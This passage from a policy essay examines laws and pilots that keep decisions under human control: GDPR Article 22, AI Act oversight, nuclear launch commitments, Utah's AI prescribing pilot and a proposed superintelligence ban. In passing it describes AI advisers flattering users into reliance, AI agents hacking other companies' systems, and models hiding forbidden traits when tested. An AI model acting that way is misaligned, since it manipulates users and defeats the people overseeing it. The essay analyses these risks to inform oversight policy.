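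In the model, checking individual messages also doesn't help much, because each one may be harmless while reliance grows. A fixed limit on how much of a person's behaviour can follow the advice would preserve much of their ability to choose otherwise. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough would remove its reason to build reliance, but a person who already trusted it could still follow its advice closely within a session. Neither measure would undo choices the person had already made on bad advice.

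Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, which good advice often helps them do, as well as changes in what people want and the loss of skill through disuse. The threshold of 16 rounds depends on the numbers chosen, and nobody has shown that today's chatbots plan their flattery in this way. The limit on influence is hard to put into practice because someone outside the relationship has to enforce it. If the officials responsible relied on the same advisers, their judgement of where to set the limit could drift along with everyone else's.

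## Laws and procedures that reserve decisions for people

Only someone outside the relationship, usually the state, can enforce a limit on an adviser's influence. Few laws deal with private advice, and most existing rules cover decisions that institutions make about people. Some require a person to make the decision, or to reconsider it on request. Others require only that somebody can stop the machine. A bill in the US Congress would ban building certain machines.

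### A right to human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. It binds both companies and public bodies. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

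Because of the word "solely", a bank could get round the article by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends and calling the decision human. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline and argued that it supplied information while lenders made the decisions.

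The court ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the lender could not give a proper one because it didn't know how the score worked.

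The phrase "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold. A bank that refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores is easy to classify, but one that refuses 600 after its staff have looked at payslips and savings is much harder. Even the 990 refusals could reflect the staff's honest agreement with a very good score. A regulator could check this by giving staff the same files without the score and counting how many applicants they still refuse, though Article 22 doesn't require such a test.

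Applicants usually see only the refusal, so most breaches are discovered because somebody complains or asks for their data. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that organisations must therefore explain intelligibly how they actually used the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

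Courts can also check whether a person meaningfully reviewed a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. The drivers had the support of a union and lawyers, which most people who are refused a loan do not have.

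The protection could become narrower because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That proposal is separate from the changes to the EU's AI Act that lawmakers adopted in 2026. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the provision that the AI Act generally does not affect the GDPR.

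### The power to stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. A related article requires employers and agencies that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve individual decisions, except in some uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

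None of this applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, enacted a delay. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. For systems meant for public authorities, the law firm lists 2 August 2030, which the original Act set for systems in use before the duties began.

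According to Cooley, a product lawfully on sale before the deadline is also exempt from the new duties as long as its design does not change materially. A hiring program launched in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14. This gives developers a reason to launch early, although AI products change so often that many would lose the exemption fairly soon.

Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to demand a system's documentation and logs, and to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. An inspector can check that a stop button works much more easily than that the overseer would press it when necessary. The standards are unfinished, so they could still require companies to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch. Without evidence of this kind, Article 14 is open to Green's criticism that a promise of oversight makes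 a doubtful system look acceptable.

### A human decision to use force

The use of nuclear weapons is the clearest case of a decision that governments want to keep for people. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This political statement created no legal duty, Russia took no part in it, and a later president could abandon it without telling anyone.

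In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A defence act passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires "positive human actions".

The word "informing" in the review matters because a president who alone can order a launch still depends on what the warning systems report. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. If a machine had merged the warning with other data and presented only a confident conclusion, he would have had less to go on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms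 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that uses AI to interpret incoming information for commanders and includes plans to integrate nuclear command and control. A government could adopt such a strategy without violating the wording of the Lima commitment.

Nobody has a good way to detect a breach of a rule that a person must approve any nuclear launch. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether a launch system waits for a person. A software update could remove that step overnight, and satellites would not detect the change. Older forms of arms control are weakening too, since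 New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

The rules for other weapons are less strict. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. An air-defence battery that fired unless its operator cancelled could comply if officers had used suitable judgement in deciding where and when to switch it on. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive binds only the Pentagon, which wrote it and can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders would probably learn of a breach only through a leak, an inquiry or a disaster.

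States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. Many want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons people can't adequately control and restrict the others. The talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block an agreement, and no treaty is in force. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a General Assembly committee's resolution urging progress towards one, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he still opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

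### Utah's staged withdrawal

Medicine allows more gradual arrangements, because a doctor can correct many decisions after they take effect. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot's stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews decisions after the system has made them, then checks only a weekly sample for later patients.

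The pilot's thresholds are numbers of patients, which measure how much the system has been used, not how well it has performed. If the true rate of serious errors were 3%, the physician would still have about a 5% chance of finding none among the first 100 patients, so a clean record at that point is only weak evidence against rates below 3%. A clean record over 500 patients would lower that figure to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every serious error, and they would double if the physician noticed only half.

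The first step should therefore depend on evidence about the physician as well as the machine. For some patients, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, and the pilot could count how often the two differed and which was right. Planting errors in the system's choices would show how many the physician misses. The cases should include difficult ones, such as patients who are pregnant or who have rosacea, which can look like acne, because even a hundred straightforward cases in teenagers would be a poor test of the physician or the machine.

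Before the state moves from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample, it should also know what happened to the patients. Acne creams commonly take six weeks or more to work. If the system treated 500 people in its first month, it would reach the last stage before anyone knew whether most of the treatments had helped. A minimum follow-up period would prevent this, and a few months' delay would do little harm, since patients can still get the treatment in the meantime.

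Sampling finds problems slowly unless the sample is large. If the service grew to 1,000 patients a week, the physician checked 20 of them, and an update raised the rate of serious errors to 2%, each week's sample would have about a one in three chance of including an error. Finding one would take three weeks on average, and by then about 60 patients would have received a bad prescription. Checking 100 patients a week would raise the weekly chance to 87%.

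The state should also decide in advance what would bring back human approval. One possible rule would restore it after two serious errors in a batch of 100 checked cases. A batch would trigger this rule about 80% of the time if the true rate of serious errors were 3%, and about 9% of the time if it were 0.5%. That 9% is a tolerable rate of false alarms for acne but might not be for a service that patients can't do without. Some events should restore approval before any errors appear, such as a new version of the model, a longer list of drugs or a different group of patients, because the earlier record may no longer apply.

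Restoring physician approval also requires enough doctors. One physician can approve 100 prescriptions, but probably not 1,000 a week on top of other work. If the company kept no others available, restoring approval would in practice mean closing the service. Utah could accept that for acne, because patients can see a doctor instead. Another company's AI already renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs in Utah, and closing that service would be harder to accept because people with chronic conditions may come to rely on it.

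### A ban on building

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them.

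Under the bill, people could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, calls the "corporate death penalty". The bill is not law, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

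In support of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sanders's office, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. All three companies had promised to pause or stop development if they could not make it safe, and the sponsors argue that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. OpenAI shelved a model for safety reasons within a week of the bill's introduction, which is evidence against that claim, although the company was applying its own standard. A law would also bind every American developer at once, so none would fall behind domestic competitors by stopping. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

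The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of six "precursor" traits, and most of the dispute about definitions concerns this list. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include deceiving people and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers.

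A supporter could reply that the bill should stop some of today's systems. But Casar also told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. These aims conflict because a model that is good at designing medicines could probably also help considerably with designing poisons. The bill could separate the two uses only by specifying how much help with poisons is too much, and with what safeguards, and the department would have to measure this for each model.

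Some parts would be easier to enforce than others. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about a month to reach the 10²⁵ threshold. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, and its operator keeps records. However, the computing power needed for a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, according to the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. After two years at that rate, a system that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. This decline doesn't affect the precursor traits, but regulators can find them only by testing, and a system that recognises a test may hide them.

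Developers also worry that training can produce abilities nobody planned, so a company might learn that its model has a forbidden trait only when it already possesses the model. Reason also criticises the bill for punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Limiting the penalties to intentional violations would make it very hard to convict anyone, since few developers set out to build a deceptive system. A grace period for companies to report and remove a trait without penalty would solve much of the problem of unplanned traits, and would give companies less reason to avoid looking for them.

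In an online note, Arvind Narayanan argues for a narrower target: closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people in between. He considers it more important and easier to regulate than superintelligence or computing power. He writes that people need not be involved in every task, but the whole process must contain enough points where they can oversee it. Casar moved in a similar direction in November, when he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, a term that the September bill uses once and never defines. An inspector could examine how a company gets from one model to the next more directly than whether a model counts as superintelligent. But the company could meet a requirement for human approval by appointing someone who approves everything.

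One objection to a ban is that it would stop American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Trump has told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If a superintelligent system would obey its makers, a country that stopped alone would take a large risk. If nobody could control it, winning the race would not protect the winner, and a pause by the leading country would at least reduce the pressure on the others. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI could take control, not only about China. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the ban's sponsors but did not endorse it. He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

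The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft of one. The agreement would take effect in stages and includes ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. This partly solves the problem that Fujimoto and Benz raise, because chips, unlike software, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Monitoring chips could reveal a large training run, but it would be much less useful for finding an existing system, since running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

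### Who can change the aims

A rule can require a person to approve every decision and still let the supplier set the machine's aims. Suppose the person approves everything. If the outcomes would be the same without the rule, it adds only a formality. This is the case when a bank clerk confirms every credit score or a physician approves Utah's prescriptions by habit. A careful reviewer can correct only the case at hand. If the instructions favour cheap treatments over effective ones, the physician can change one patient's prescription, but the same instructions will apply to the next patient.

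The SCHUFA judgment has a wider effect because it puts duties on the firm that wrote the formula, which can correct a fault for everybody. It still affects aims only indirectly, because applicants can learn how the score treats them and challenge it, but can't decide that lending should reward something other than likely repayment. Article 14 has a similar limit, since the overseer can halt a hiring system but the developer and employer choose what it looks for. Halting the system does protect human authority if somebody with power over its aims must then decide whether to restart it.

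The nuclear commitments directly protect a decision about ends, because whether to start a nuclear war is not a technical step towards an aim others have already chosen. But they leave that decision to one or a few people, so the public has no control over it, even though humans do.

A ban on superintelligence would be the strongest protection against an AI takeover if governments could enforce it, but it would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. A welfare ministry could let permitted software decide every payment, and a bank could let it decide every loan, without breaking the ban. People would lose control of these decisions even though no system had planned to disempower them.

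Permissions that expire would do more to keep people in control of those aims. Utah could let its pilot end after a year unless a public body reviewed the results, voted to renew it, and confirmed what the system should aim for. Supporters would then have to justify continuing the pilot, whereas under a permanent permission opponents have to justify stopping it. Legislators could still renew it without reading the evidence, just as tired users approve an agent's requests. They would have little choice but to renew it if no doctors were left to take over, so renewal should also depend on a recent trial run without the system.
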